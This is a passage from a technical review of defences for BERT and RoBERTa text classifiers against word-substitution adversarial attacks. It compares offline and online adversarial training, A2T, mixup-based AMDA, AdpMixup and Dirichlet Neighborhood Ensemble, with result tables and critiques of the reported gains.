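The SST-2 results are the hardest to explain by limited coverage, because the attack spaces are small enough to cover. The typical text has an estimated 28 versions, or about seven under the 10% limit. Adding 12 random versions per sentence raised accuracy under attack only from 80.5% to 84.2%, while clean accuracy was 91.5%. If too few examples were the main problem, that many should have nearly solved it.

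Online random search is an even stricter test. If its 1,000 draws per text were roughly uniform, they would almost certainly include all 28 versions, or all 100 versions of a longer sentence. For most training texts, the model therefore trained on the worst version in the attack space, chosen anew on each pass. Accuracy under attack was still only 84.9%, compared with 91.7% on clean text. This nearly exhaustive search reduced the gap from 11.4 points with ordinary training to 6.8.

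Missing versions of the training texts can hardly explain most of the remaining errors. More likely, the model did not fully generalize to new sentences. Ivgi and Berant attacked only development texts, so their results do not show how well the model resisted attacks on its training sentences.

The figure of 28 is an estimate for an average text, though, and long sentences have far larger attack spaces. A 40-word sentence with the same proportions would have about 12 replaceable words, and an attacker who could change four of them could produce roughly 20,000 versions. If such sentences account for most of the errors, coverage may still be part of the problem.

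The average length of 8.9 words is also short for a film-review sentence. SST-2's usual training set contains many phrases cut from longer sentences, while the 872 development texts are complete sentences, so the average probably describes the training texts better than the test texts. If so, the model was trained on phrases with a handful of versions and then tested on sentences with a hundred or more. Some errors may not be real errors, since people also found SST-2 texts slightly harder to label after a BFF attack.

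Still, many successful attacks on short texts change only one word. Xu and colleagues found that 49.2% of TextFooler's successes against BERT on MR sentences were single-word changes, compared with 17.0% on the longer AG News items. For CLARE, an attack that uses a masked language model, the share on MR was 66.2%. A sentence with six replaceable words and an average of 2.4 substitutes for each has only about 14 one-word changes. To address these errors, a developer could add all of those changes to the training data without covering the exponentially many combinations of substitutions.

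### Other searches in the same attack space

A model trained against one search might learn to resist only the kind of text that search produces. Ivgi and Berant tested this by attacking each model separately with four searches, all limited to the same substitutions. One was a genetic attack they had not used in training. The table gives each model's accuracy on IMDB under each search.

| Training | Random (%) | TextFooler (%) | BFF (%) | Genetic (%) |
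|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1 | 70.2 | 49.9 | 54.1 |
| Offline, hardest of 1,000 random versions | 74.8 | 74.7 | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| Offline TextFooler | 67.7 | 77.5 | 52.5 | 56.7 |
| Offline BFF | 75.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 64.1 |
| Online random search | 87.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| Online TextFooler | 81.1 | 84.2 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| Online BFF | 87.0 | 84.9 | 79.0 | 81.9 |

The robustness gained from online BFF carried over well to other attacks. Online BFF raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 54.1% to 81.9%, about as large a gain as under BFF itself. No other model did better under any of the four attacks. On BoolQ, accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 52.0% to 70.3%.

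The weaker searches gave more specialised protection. After online training with TextFooler, the model scored 84.2% under TextFooler but only 69.7% under BFF. A developer who tested with the training attack alone would overestimate the model's robustness by at least 14 points. Compared with online TextFooler training, online random search made the model much more accurate under the genetic attack and much less accurate under TextFooler. The genetic attack also relies on random changes, so it may find texts similar to those from random search. Offline training with TextFooler lowered accuracy under the random attack from 73.1% to 67.7%, although this comes from a single run.

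No single attack found every error. The ordinary model still classified 49.9% of reviews correctly under BFF alone, but only 41.2% under BFF and TextFooler together, so TextFooler fooled it on a further 9% or so of reviews. With larger budgets, BFF and the genetic attack kept finding new errors, particularly on IMDB, while the random attack and TextFooler levelled off. The 78.9% for online BFF therefore probably somewhat overstates the model's true robust accuracy.

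For online random search on BoolQ, reported accuracy is 66.0% under the combined attack but 60.1% under BFF alone. Adding a second attack can't raise accuracy on the same model and texts, so one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different run.

These tests vary only the search method, so a model that resists every search through one list of synonyms may still fail when an attacker uses words that are not on the list.

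### Making repeated attacks cheaper

Yoo and Qi designed A2T ("Attacking to Training") to make repeated attacks computationally practical. It generates new adversarial examples before each epoch instead of at every step. The examples are therefore based on a model at most one epoch out of date, which puts A2T between offline and online augmentation. The model first trains for one epoch on the original data, then for three epochs on that data plus new adversarial examples equal to 20% of its size.

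Yoo and Qi chose this schedule partly because of memory limits. Many attacks run a second network to check each substitution, and training BERT already fills much of a graphics processor's memory. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder for this check, which can take up to nine gigabytes. A2T instead uses a version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and this takes about a tenth as much memory as the encoder.

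A2T also ranks words more cheaply. TextFooler's ranking by deletion can take hundreds of runs of the classifier on a long review. A2T calculates how strongly the training loss $L$ responds to small changes in each word's embedding $e_i$, and uses the size of that response as the word's importance:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for ranking all the words. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler, 8,760 when only TextFooler's ranking method was changed, and 5,988 with A2T, or about six seconds per review. At A2T's speed, collecting 4,000 adversarial examples for one epoch would take about 15 hours if the attack succeeded on 43% of training reviews, its success rate on test reviews before adversarial training.

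Adding more adversarial examples did not always make the model more robust. On IMDB, Yoo and Qi varied the number of adversarial examples from 0% to 100% of the number of original reviews, and the attack success rate was lowest at 20%. For a fixed amount of computing time, it may therefore be better to attack a small part of the data repeatedly than to attack all of it once. They did not test this directly, because they included no offline version of A2T.

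The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against BERT before and after A2T training, so lower is better. BAE takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions, and PSO takes them from HowNet.

| Attack | IMDB, ordinary (%) | IMDB, A2T (%) | MR, ordinary (%) | MR, A2T (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own attack | 42.9 | 12.7 | 20.9 | 13.2 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 66.0 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| PWWS | 87.5 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
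| BAE | 60.5 | 46.7 | 52.6 | 51.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 | 16.5 | 81.6 | 73.2 |

On IMDB, the protection clearly extended to attacks with other substitutes and looser rules, though TextFooler and PWWS still succeeded on about two thirds of reviews. On the short MR sentences, augmentation brought almost no benefit except against A2T's own attack and, to a lesser extent, PSO. IMDB's long reviews have much larger attack spaces, so if the number of possible versions of a text determined how well augmentation works, it should have worked better on MR. The difference may arise because MR's training set is less than half the size of IMDB's and its sentences contain fewer clues to the correct label.

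Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained model on saved texts that had fooled ordinary BERT. The model labelled 94% of TextFooler's saved IMDB texts correctly, but new TextFooler attacks on it succeeded two times out of three. Si and colleagues found the same gap between fixed and fresh test sets after changing only the random seed.

Augmentation without an attack achieved part of A2T's gain on IMDB. Yoo and Qi trained other models on a similar number of texts that they had translated into German and back, which lowered the success rate of A2T's attack from 42.9% to 33.1%. SSMBA, another general method for producing new training texts, lowered it to 29.5%. On MR, SSMBA left the success rate about the same and back-translation reduced it by less than two points.

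A2T's choice of substitutes also mattered. TextFooler succeeded against ordinarily trained BERT on 55.9% of Yelp reviews. The rate was 57.9% after A2T training with embedding-based synonyms, and 67.7% after A2T training with words predicted by a masked language model. Yoo and Qi suspect that the predicted words often change the meaning, so the model trains on texts with wrong labels. Running the attack more often cannot correct this and may produce more mislabelled texts.

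### Later work

Few studies directly compare all three approaches for word substitutions, and most later work generates new attacks as the model changes. For example, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes adversarial training of classifiers with up to 11.6 billion parameters. Each round adds 200 new examples, optimised against the current model, to a growing pool. The next round's 1,000 training texts come partly from this pool and partly from clean data. The model therefore trains on old attacks as well as new ones, which should make it less likely to forget earlier corrections. Performance on clean data usually stayed the same or improved.

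*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reduces the computation needed to repeat attacks on embeddings during training. If an attack takes $T$ gradient steps for each of $N$ training texts in each of $E$ epochs, training needs $NE(T+1)$ backward passes through the network, including one per text per epoch to update the model. The paper argues that several steps are redundant for language models and uses one, which reduces the total to $2NE$. Ordinary adversarial training with ten steps per attack would need 5.5 times as many. The time saved can be used to train for more epochs.

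The clearest recent comparison of fixed and regenerated adversarial examples uses numerical inputs rather than text. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) tested logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, against small changes to its inputs. One model trained on the clean data plus ten adversarial copies made against a fixed model, and another trained on attacks regenerated against its current state during training. New attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time against the first model and 0.8% against the second. When the attacker could make changes twice as large, the rates rose to 32.2% and 1.6%.

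Ten copies probably helped so little because the most damaging direction for a linear classifier depends only on its weights and the label. All ten copies of an input therefore move it in nearly the same direction, and retraining changes the weights, which changes the direction of the next attack. The size of the gap may differ for text classifiers, because they are not linear and word substitutions can move a text only in certain directions. On IMDB, BFF examples made during training also protected BERT much better than BFF examples made beforehand.

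## Mixing the representations of training examples

Running new attacks throughout training can take hundreds of times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Mixup averages pairs of existing training examples to produce new ones, which takes almost no extra computation. Si and colleagues' method, AMDA (Adversarial and Mixup Data Augmentation), combines mixup with ADA.

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced the technique and tested it mainly on images. It takes two random training examples, with inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ and labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and forms the weighted averages

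$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Each label is a list of numbers, with a one for the correct class and zeros for the rest. The weight $\lambda$ is drawn from $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$, a distribution over values between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 1, all weights are equally likely. A small $\alpha$ mostly gives weights near 0 or 1, so most mixtures are nearly identical to one of the originals. A large $\alpha$ gives weights near one half.

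Suppose two numbers represent each film review. A positive review is $(0.8, -0.2)$ with the label $(1, 0)$, and a negative review is $(-0.4, 0.6)$ with the label $(0, 1)$. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the mixed input is $(0.44, 0.04)$ and its label is $(0.7, 0.3)$. Training then pushes the network to assign this point a 70% probability of being positive.

Over many pairs, the network learns to change its output gradually between one example and another. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that, at points between training images, the network trained with mixup less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image, and its output was less sensitive to small changes in the input. Mixup also reduced one network's error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 5.6% to 4.2%. Mixing only images with the same label did not produce these gains.

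Averaging two images is easy because each image is a grid of numbers. Text is harder to average because no word is 70% "good" and 30% "awful", so a developer can instead mix word embeddings or hidden representations, which are the vectors that the network's layers compute from the text.

### How AMDA works

AMDA mixes hidden representations, as follows.

1. Add adversarial examples to the original data by ordinary offline ADA.
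2. Draw random pairs from the combined data. A pair may contain two original texts, two adversarial texts or one of each.
3. Run both texts through the network up to layer 7, 9 or 12, chosen at random, and mix their vectors there. The SMix variant mixes only the vector of the special marker token, which serves as a summary of the text. The TMix variant mixes the vectors of all the tokens.
4. Compute the network's output for the mixture and compare it with the mixed label.

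The training loss is the sum of an ordinary part and a mixup part:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{CE}(f(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} L_{KL}(f(\hat{x}_i), \hat{y}_i).$$

The first sum is the usual cross-entropy training loss over all the original and adversarial texts. The second sum is over the mixtures and uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the output is from the mixed label. For a mixture weighted 70% positive and 30% negative, this loss is zero if the output has exactly those probabilities.

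At layer 12, the two variants should have the same effect, because the classifier's final layer uses only the summary token's vector. At layers 7 and 9, TMix also mixes the other tokens by position, so the fifth token of one review mixes with the fifth token of another, even if the two words are unrelated.

### Results under fresh attacks

Si and colleagues tested AMDA on all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences, 488 IMDB reviews and a tenth of the AG News test set. They attacked each model anew after training. The table gives accuracy under attack, including for mixup without adversarial examples.

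| Model and dataset | Attack | No defence (%) | ADA (%) | TMix alone (%) | SMix alone (%) | AMDA-TMix (%) | AMDA-SMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | PWWS | 14.83 | 27.18 | 21.20 | 22.52 | 38.82 | 31.52 |
| BERT, SST-2 | TextFooler | 2.97 | 9.01 | 3.51 | 4.61 | 13.23 | 17.35 |
| BERT, IMDB | PWWS | 24.18 | 25.82 | 43.24 | 31.97 | 51.02 | 60.86 |
| BERT, IMDB | TextFooler | 1.64 | 3.07 | 0.00 | 2.66 | 4.51 | 17.42 |
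| RoBERTa, SST-2 | PWWS | 28.39 | 25.26 | 30.04 | 31.52 | 36.74 | 41.85 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | TextFooler | 5.44 | 9.67 | 11.04 | 8.29 | 13.78 | 16.80 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | PWWS | 28.07 | 24.80 | 44.06 | 41.39 | 50.41 | 55.12 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | TextFooler | 6.35 | 12.50 | 21.11 | 22.34 | 51.84 | 49.18 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | PWWS | 47.50 | 66.97 | 45.66 | 45.13 | 69.74 | 70.00 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | TextFooler | 25.53 | 44.61 | 26.58 | 22.63 | 56.32 | 51.32 |

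Both variants of AMDA did better than ADA in every comparison. The largest gain was for RoBERTa on IMDB under TextFooler, where AMDA-TMix reached 51.84%, compared with 12.50% for ADA and 6.35% without a defence. On AG News, where ADA already worked well, mixup added only 3 points under PWWS but nearly 12 under TextFooler.

AMDA-TMix almost completely failed with BERT on the same reviews and against the same attack. Under TextFooler, the model classified 22 of the 488 reviews correctly (4.51%), compared with 15 for ADA and eight without a defence. An undefended BERT with a different random seed had classified 17 correctly. AMDA-SMix did better, with 85, but TextFooler still fooled it on most of the reviews. Si and colleagues do not explain why TMix worked so well for RoBERTa and so badly for BERT.

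With only 488 reviews, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so the difference between TMix and SMix for RoBERTa under TextFooler means little. Each defence also has only one result per row. A new seed could move undefended RoBERTa from 16% to 28% on IMDB under PWWS, but most of AMDA's gains over the undefended models are considerably larger than that. Si and colleagues also chose the number of adversarial examples and $\alpha$ by trying several values, but they do not say on which texts. If they used the test texts, the reported accuracies are somewhat too high.

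They claim that AMDA avoids most of ADA's loss of clean accuracy. This was true for BERT on SST-2, where ADA with PWWS examples lost about one point and AMDA-TMix gained slightly, reaching 91.54%. But across all ten rows and both variants, AMDA had higher clean accuracy than ADA in 12 of 20 comparisons, lower in seven and the same in one. Most of the differences are under one percentage point, so AMDA probably has little effect on clean accuracy.

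### Independent tests

Two other groups tested AMDA and found much smaller benefits. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared it with ADA and other defences on BERT, using 1,000 test texts per dataset. The attacks included BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from BERT, and TextBugger, limited here to word substitutions. An attack could change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review and 30% in an AG News item.

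| Dataset | Attack | No defence (%) | ADA (%) | AMDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 19.1 | 38.6 | 37.5 |
| AG News | TextBugger | 23.5 | 43.3 | 36.4 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 27.2 | 42.9 | 39.1 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 10.3 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| IMDB | TextBugger | 5.3 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 5.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

Mixup did not improve ADA in this test, and may have made it worse against TextBugger. If Si and colleagues' findings had carried over, the limit on changed words should have favoured AMDA. In their tests of BERT on IMDB, TextFooler had to change an average of 17.2% of the words against AMDA-TMix and 13.9% against AMDA-SMix, compared with 11.8% against ADA. Li and colleagues also made the task harder by giving the defences a different list of synonyms from the attacker's, but this applied to ADA as well.

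Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, tested AMDA on RoBERTa and averaged the results over three seeds. AMDA raised accuracy under TextFooler from 40.2% to 41.8% on SST-2, from 42.9% to 44.3% on AG News and from 28.2% to 32.0% on BoolQ. Its largest gain was seven points, against BERT-Attack on BoolQ. A simpler defence that makes one adversarial change to the embeddings at each training step beat AMDA on all three datasets under TextFooler.

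On AG News, the original paper reported a gain of 26 to 31 points for RoBERTa under TextFooler, while Raman and colleagues found a gain of 1.4. Their undefended RoBERTa was much more robust than the original paper's RoBERTa (42.9% compared with 25.5%), which suggests their version of the attack had stricter rules. They may also have used fewer adversarial examples or a less favourable $\alpha$. They did not test ADA without mixup, so their results do not show how much mixup contributed.

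Neither group reports RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB in its main comparison, so these comparisons don't directly test the most impressive original result, the rise from 6.35% to 51.84%. The independent results still make it unlikely that AMDA generally produces gains that large.

### Attacks that replace most of the words

Si and colleagues also treat the number of words an attack has to replace as evidence of robustness. PWWS replaced 37.48% of the words in IMDB reviews when attacking undefended RoBERTa, and 59.68% when attacking RoBERTa with AMDA-TMix. The higher rate is about 128 replacements in a review of average length (215 words).

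Some of these texts probably no longer match their labels. If three quarters of the substitutes had the wrong sense, as Chiang and Lee found for PWWS on AG News, 128 replacements would include about 96 such words. A long review may still sound positive or negative, but parts of it would make little sense. Si and colleagues did not ask people to label the attacked texts.

Raman and colleagues tested machine-learning students on original and altered versions of BoolQ texts on which TextFooler had fooled one of the study's most robust models. The students answered 85% of the original questions correctly but 74% of the altered ones, and their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. They suspected tampering in 29% of the altered texts and 6% of the originals. Some of the model's apparent errors were therefore probably not errors, because the alteration had changed the answer or made the text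 too unclear to support one.

If labels often change in heavily altered reviews, AMDA is more robust than its accuracy under attack suggests. A limit of 10% on changed words, like Li and colleagues', would exclude most such reviews. However, the training data has the same problem. PWWS replaced more than a third of the words when it attacked undefended RoBERTa on IMDB test reviews, so a similar attack would also heavily alter the training examples. AMDA gives each altered example the label of the original text and then mixes it with other texts, which spreads any labeling mistakes. Label changes are less of a concern for the best IMDB result under TextFooler, since that attack replaced only 16.62% of the words.

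### Whether mixtures cover the attack space

Si and colleagues attribute AMDA's robustness to its greater coverage of the attack space. Mixup does produce many more examples than ADA. A training set of 30,000 texts has about 450 million possible pairs, and each pair gives a different mixture for every value of $\lambda$. But Si and colleagues did not measure how close these mixtures come to the texts that an attacker can produce.

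Every mixture lies on the line segment between two examples. Suppose a text has two replaceable words, and two coordinates measure how far each word's embedding has moved towards its substitute's. The original text is at $(0,0)$ and the version with both words replaced is at $(1,1)$. Mixing them gives points like $(0.5, 0.5)$, where both embeddings have moved halfway and neither belongs to a real word. An attacker who changes only one word produces $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, which are not on the segment. A long review has far more combinations of substitutions, and one segment will miss nearly all of them. Hidden layers have a more complicated geometry, but there is still no reason to expect a segment between two texts to pass close to most of the other combinations.

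AMDA also rarely mixes a text with its own adversarial version. Suppose a developer adds 5,000 adversarial texts to 25,000 reviews and draws a random partner for each of the 30,000 texts. Across the whole dataset, a review would be paired with its own adversarial version about once in every three passes. Nearly all mixtures combine two unrelated reviews, and in a two-class task about half of them combine a positive review with a negative one. An attack moves a review in the directions that particular substitutions allow, which may have little to do with the direction toward an unrelated review.

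The results for mixup alone also count against the coverage explanation. For RoBERTa on IMDB, mixing only the original reviews raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.35% to over 21%, more than ADA did, even though the training data contained no word substitutions. Under PWWS, mixup alone did much better than ADA with both models. These gains must have some cause other than training on points near the adversarial texts.

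On AG News, by contrast, mixup alone brought no clear benefit, but adding it to ADA raised accuracy under TextFooler from 44.61% to as much as 56.32%. The mixtures that included adversarial texts seem to have contributed to this gain here, which is compatible with better coverage. For RoBERTa on IMDB, AMDA's gain under TextFooler was also about twice the sum of the gains from ADA alone and mixup alone.

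A direct test would compare the vectors of newly attacked texts with the training data. If mixup works through coverage, these vectors should often lie closer to the segments that AMDA trained on than to any single training example, and the model should best resist the attacks whose vectors do. Another useful experiment would mix each text only with its own adversarial version, which would keep all the mixtures near real attacks.

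### Mixup as regularisation

The other explanation is that mixup works as regularisation, a change to training that favours simpler or smoother models. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes mixup both as a source of new data and as a regulariser. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) worked out the regularisation view mathematically in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*

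Their derivation starts by rewriting the mixture of an example $x_i$ with another example $r$:

$$\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)r = x_i + (1-\lambda)(r - x_i).$$

Mixup thus moves each training example part of the way towards another. If the step is small, the network's slope and curvature at $x_i$ give a good estimate of how the loss changes. Zhang, Deng and colleagues used this to show that the mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus three extra terms. One of them, for a network with output score $f$ and $n$ training examples, is

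$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h''(f(x_i))\;\mathbb{E}_r\!\left[\bigl(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(r-x_i)\bigr)^2\right].$$

Here $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the slope of the score at $x_i$. For the usual classification loss, the factor $h''$ is positive and largest where the network is unsure. The term is large if the score changes steeply in the directions that separate the training examples. Reducing the term makes the network less sensitive to steps in those directions. The other two terms depend on the average direction to the other examples and on the curvature of the score.

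Zhang, Deng and colleagues then connected this to adversarial attacks. For logistic regression and some simple neural networks that fit their training data, they proved that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the worst loss within a certain distance of each example. A low mixup loss therefore implies a low approximate loss under small attacks. The distance can be very small, though, and depends partly on $R$, the smallest cosine (in absolute value) between a training example and the model's gradient at that example. In a small network they trained on 100 artificial points, $R$ was 0.061. With $\alpha = 1$, the protected distance would then be about 2% of the length of the shortest input vector, although many points would have more protection.

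The proof does not cover BERT, and replacing a word is not a small step in an arbitrary direction. The proof also concerns attacks that make a single small change, while TextFooler makes a series of changes and checks the result after each one. Zhang, Deng and colleagues leave such attacks, and the combination of mixup with adversarial training, to future work. Their theory makes regularisation a plausible explanation for AMDA's gains, but it does not prove that regularisation makes a text classifier robust.

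They also analysed mixing in a hidden layer, which is closer to what AMDA does. In a two-layer network, this mixing penalises large output weights, especially in directions where the hidden vectors vary a lot. That result concerns accuracy on new data rather than robustness to attacks.

Mixing at layer 12 discourages a classifier from being too confident. Suppose the final layer gives a positive review a score of $a$ and a negative review a score of $-a$, where the score is the logarithm of the odds that the review is positive. A mixture with $\lambda = 0.7$ gets the score $0.7a - 0.3a = 0.4a$. To match the 70% label, this must equal $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. So $a$ must be about 2.1, a confidence of 89% in the original reviews. Any higher confidence increases the loss on this mixture.

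However, lower confidence alone does not make a classifier robust. Halving every score would leave every predicted label the same, so every adversarial example would still fool the classifier. To improve robustness, mixup must also change the predicted labels of some texts, for example by making the layers below less sensitive to individual words.

*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) proves that mixup is equivalent to modifying each training example in a fixed way and then adding random noise with an average of zero. This noise encourages a model to give similar outputs for similar inputs, even if the noisy examples are unrealistic.

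Regularisation can also make a model fit the original data less well. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which training with mixup fails to minimise the error on the original examples, but proves that this does not happen under fairly mild conditions. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which a quarter of the labels are positive at input −1 and three quarters at input 1. Mixing the two inputs gives average labels that rise in a straight line between them, while the model's probabilities follow a curve, so the best model for the mixtures differs from the best model for the original data. The mixup survey also reports that accuracy can decline after very long training. AMDA reduces these risks by keeping the ordinary loss on real texts.

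### More adversarial examples and repeated attacks

Si and colleagues varied the share of training texts they attacked, from 25% to 100% on SST-2 and from 5% to 20% on IMDB. A larger share did not consistently make AMDA-SMix more robust. This is weak evidence against the explanation that AMDA works mainly by covering the attack space. If it did, adding adversarial examples should help, because doubling the number of texts roughly quadruples the number of segments between them. The evidence is weak because extra adversarial examples can also bring more wrong labels. Si and colleagues also tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 8, and none was best across datasets.

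Generating new adversarial examples in every epoch by attacking the current model, instead of once in advance, removed almost all of AMDA's benefit for RoBERTa on SST-2.

| Training | PWWS (%) | TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 28.39 | 5.44 |
| AMDA-TMix, examples generated once | 36.74 | 13.78 |
| AMDA-TMix, new examples each epoch | 28.45 | 6.26 |
| AMDA-SMix, examples generated once | 41.85 | 16.80 |
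| AMDA-SMix, new examples each epoch | 28.78 | 7.69 |

All four results with new examples fall within the range that undefended RoBERTa reached with different seeds. By contrast, Ivgi and Berant, who used augmentation without mixup, found that online training with their BFF search did slightly better than offline training on SST-2 and far better on IMDB.

Si and colleagues suggest that the early attacks were too easy, because the model had not yet learned the task well and a small change could fool it. The examples from those attacks would then teach it little about the errors of a finished model. This explanation is reasonable, and Yoo and Qi's A2T avoids the problem by training on clean data for one epoch before the first attack. But Ivgi and Berant describe no such delay, and their online training still worked. Attacks in later epochs should also have found harder examples.

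The settings may also have contributed. Si and colleagues kept the number of adversarial examples and the value of $\alpha$ that they had chosen for examples generated once, although generating new examples each epoch might require different values. The model also trains on each new example for only one epoch, whereas it trains on a fixed example in every epoch. Ivgi and Berant filtered their substitutes more strictly, so repeated attacks would have added fewer mislabelled texts. Since the failure comes from one model and one dataset, it is only weak evidence about online augmentation in general. Repeating the experiment with a delayed first attack, and with mixup switched off, would show whether the early attacks or the combination with mixup caused the failure.

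### Mixing model weights instead of texts

AdpMixup, the method of Nguyen and Le (2024), in *ADAPTERS MIXUP*, mixes the weights of models instead of the representations of texts. It uses adapters, small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains while the pretrained network stays fixed. One adapter trains on clean texts and another on adversarial texts. For each new input, AdpMixup combines them as

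$$\theta = \theta_0 + \beta\,\Delta\theta_{clean} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta\theta_{adv},$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the pretrained parameters and each $\Delta\theta$ for an adapter.

The weight $\beta$ depends on how uncertain the models' predictions are for the input, which Nguyen and Le measure by entropy. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally probable, and they expect the clean model to have high entropy on adversarial texts. Suppose its entropy ranges from 0 to 0.6 on a sample of 100 clean training texts, and a new text has an entropy of 0.45. The clean adapter's share is then $(0.6 - 0.45)/0.6$, or 25%. AdpMixup averages this share with a similar estimate from the adversarial adapter.

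The table gives RoBERTa's average results over five datasets and four word-substitution attacks, all of which the developer knew in advance.

| Method | Clean texts (%) | Adversarial texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 91.7 | 49.7 |
| Adversarial data only | 55.7 | 69.8 |
| One model trained on both | 89.8 | 65.6 |
| Both adapters with equal weights | 90.6 | 66.7 |
| AdpMixup | 91.6 | 71.4 |

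AdpMixup kept nearly all of the accuracy on clean texts and did better on adversarial texts than a single model trained on both. When the developer knew only one attack, AdpMixup's accuracy on texts from other word-substitution attacks was 65.7%, compared with 60.4% for the single model. With three known attacks, the figures were 69.1% and 64.0%. A developer can add an adapter for a new attack without retraining the others.

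Nguyen and Le did not compare AdpMixup with AMDA. They describe testing on datasets of adversarial texts but do not clearly state whether they ran new attacks on the defended models. If they used fixed texts, part of the gain may come from training a different model rather than from the defence. An attacker who knew about AdpMixup could search for texts that make the clean model confidently wrong. That model's entropy would be low, so AdpMixup would give more weight to the adapter that the attack had already fooled.

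## Training on regions of the embedding space

AMDA mostly averages pairs of unrelated texts, so few of the results are likely to resemble an attack. A developer can instead average each word with its own allowed substitutes. The possible averages form a continuous region of embedding space, and training can search that region for points that the classifier gets wrong.

The search relies on the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each number of the input. Words are separate points in the embedding space, so no small change turns "good" into "great". Within a continuous region, however, one forward and one backward pass through the network give a direction to move each word's embedding in a review.

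### Balls, boxes and convex hulls

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates. "Good" is at $(0,0)$, and its allowed substitutes are "fine" at $(2,1)$ and "great" at $(1,2)$. Three kinds of region could represent these options.

- A ball around "good" needs a radius of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, to reach both substitutes. Its area is then 15.7, most of it in directions where there is no substitute. A ball of radius 1 contains neither substitute.
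- The smallest axis-aligned box that contains all three words runs from 0 to 2 on both axes and has an area of 4. It includes the corner $(2,0)$, which may be close to an unrelated word.
- The convex hull is the triangle between the three words, with an area of 1.5.

The differences are much greater in real embeddings. With 300 coordinates, the hull of three words is still a flat triangle, while the box usually extends in all 300 directions. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that the box's unnecessary volume can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

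In a whole text, each position has its own hull. The combined region is the smallest convex region that contains every allowed version of the text. For an average IMDB review, this region contains about $10^{64}$ texts, and about 450 weights, one for each allowed word, are enough to describe any point in it. But training uses only a few of these points at each step.

### Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble

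Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, replace each word's embedding with a weighted average of the embeddings $e_j$ in its substitution set:

$$\nu = \sum_j \beta_j e_j, \qquad \beta_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \beta_j = 1.$$

In the example above, weights of 0.1 for "good", 0.8 for "fine" and 0.1 for "great" give the point $(1.7, 1.0)$, close to "fine".

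The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends mixup's Beta distribution to more than two items. The concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the weight is spread across the words. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, one word gets nearly all the weight, and the point resembles a real substitution. If $\alpha$ is 1, all combinations of weights are equally likely. If $\alpha$ is very large, the points are near the unweighted average, here $(1,1)$.

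Training on a text with Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) works as follows.

1. Expand each word's hull by adding the substitutes of its substitutes, with less than half the average weight of the direct ones.
2. Draw a random point from the expanded hull of every word.
3. Search for a worse point. DNE writes the weights as $\beta = \mathrm{softmax}(\eta)$ and repeatedly changes $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the probability $p$ of the correct label:

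$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \eta}.$$

4. Train on the points from every step of the search.

The softmax always produces positive weights that sum to one, so the search stays inside the convex hull of the embeddings of a word and its substitutes. Each point in the search is a weighted average of these embeddings, so a training update moves them together.

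At test time, DNE makes 16 random versions of the input by drawing a point from the ordinary hull of each word. It then averages the 16 predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones. Step 1 expands the hull because an attacker may already have replaced some of the words. If "good" has been replaced with "fine", the test-time points come from the hull around "fine", which may include words that were never substitutes for "good". The expansion carries some risk, because a substitute's substitutes may not share the original word's meaning. In Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, longer chains of substitutes connected "good" to "bad".

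Zhou and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset with the 2018 genetic attack, without its language-model filter. The table gives accuracy under attack. "Random synonyms" means replacing every word at random in both training and testing, and averaging the predictions. "Box" is certified training on axis-aligned boxes.

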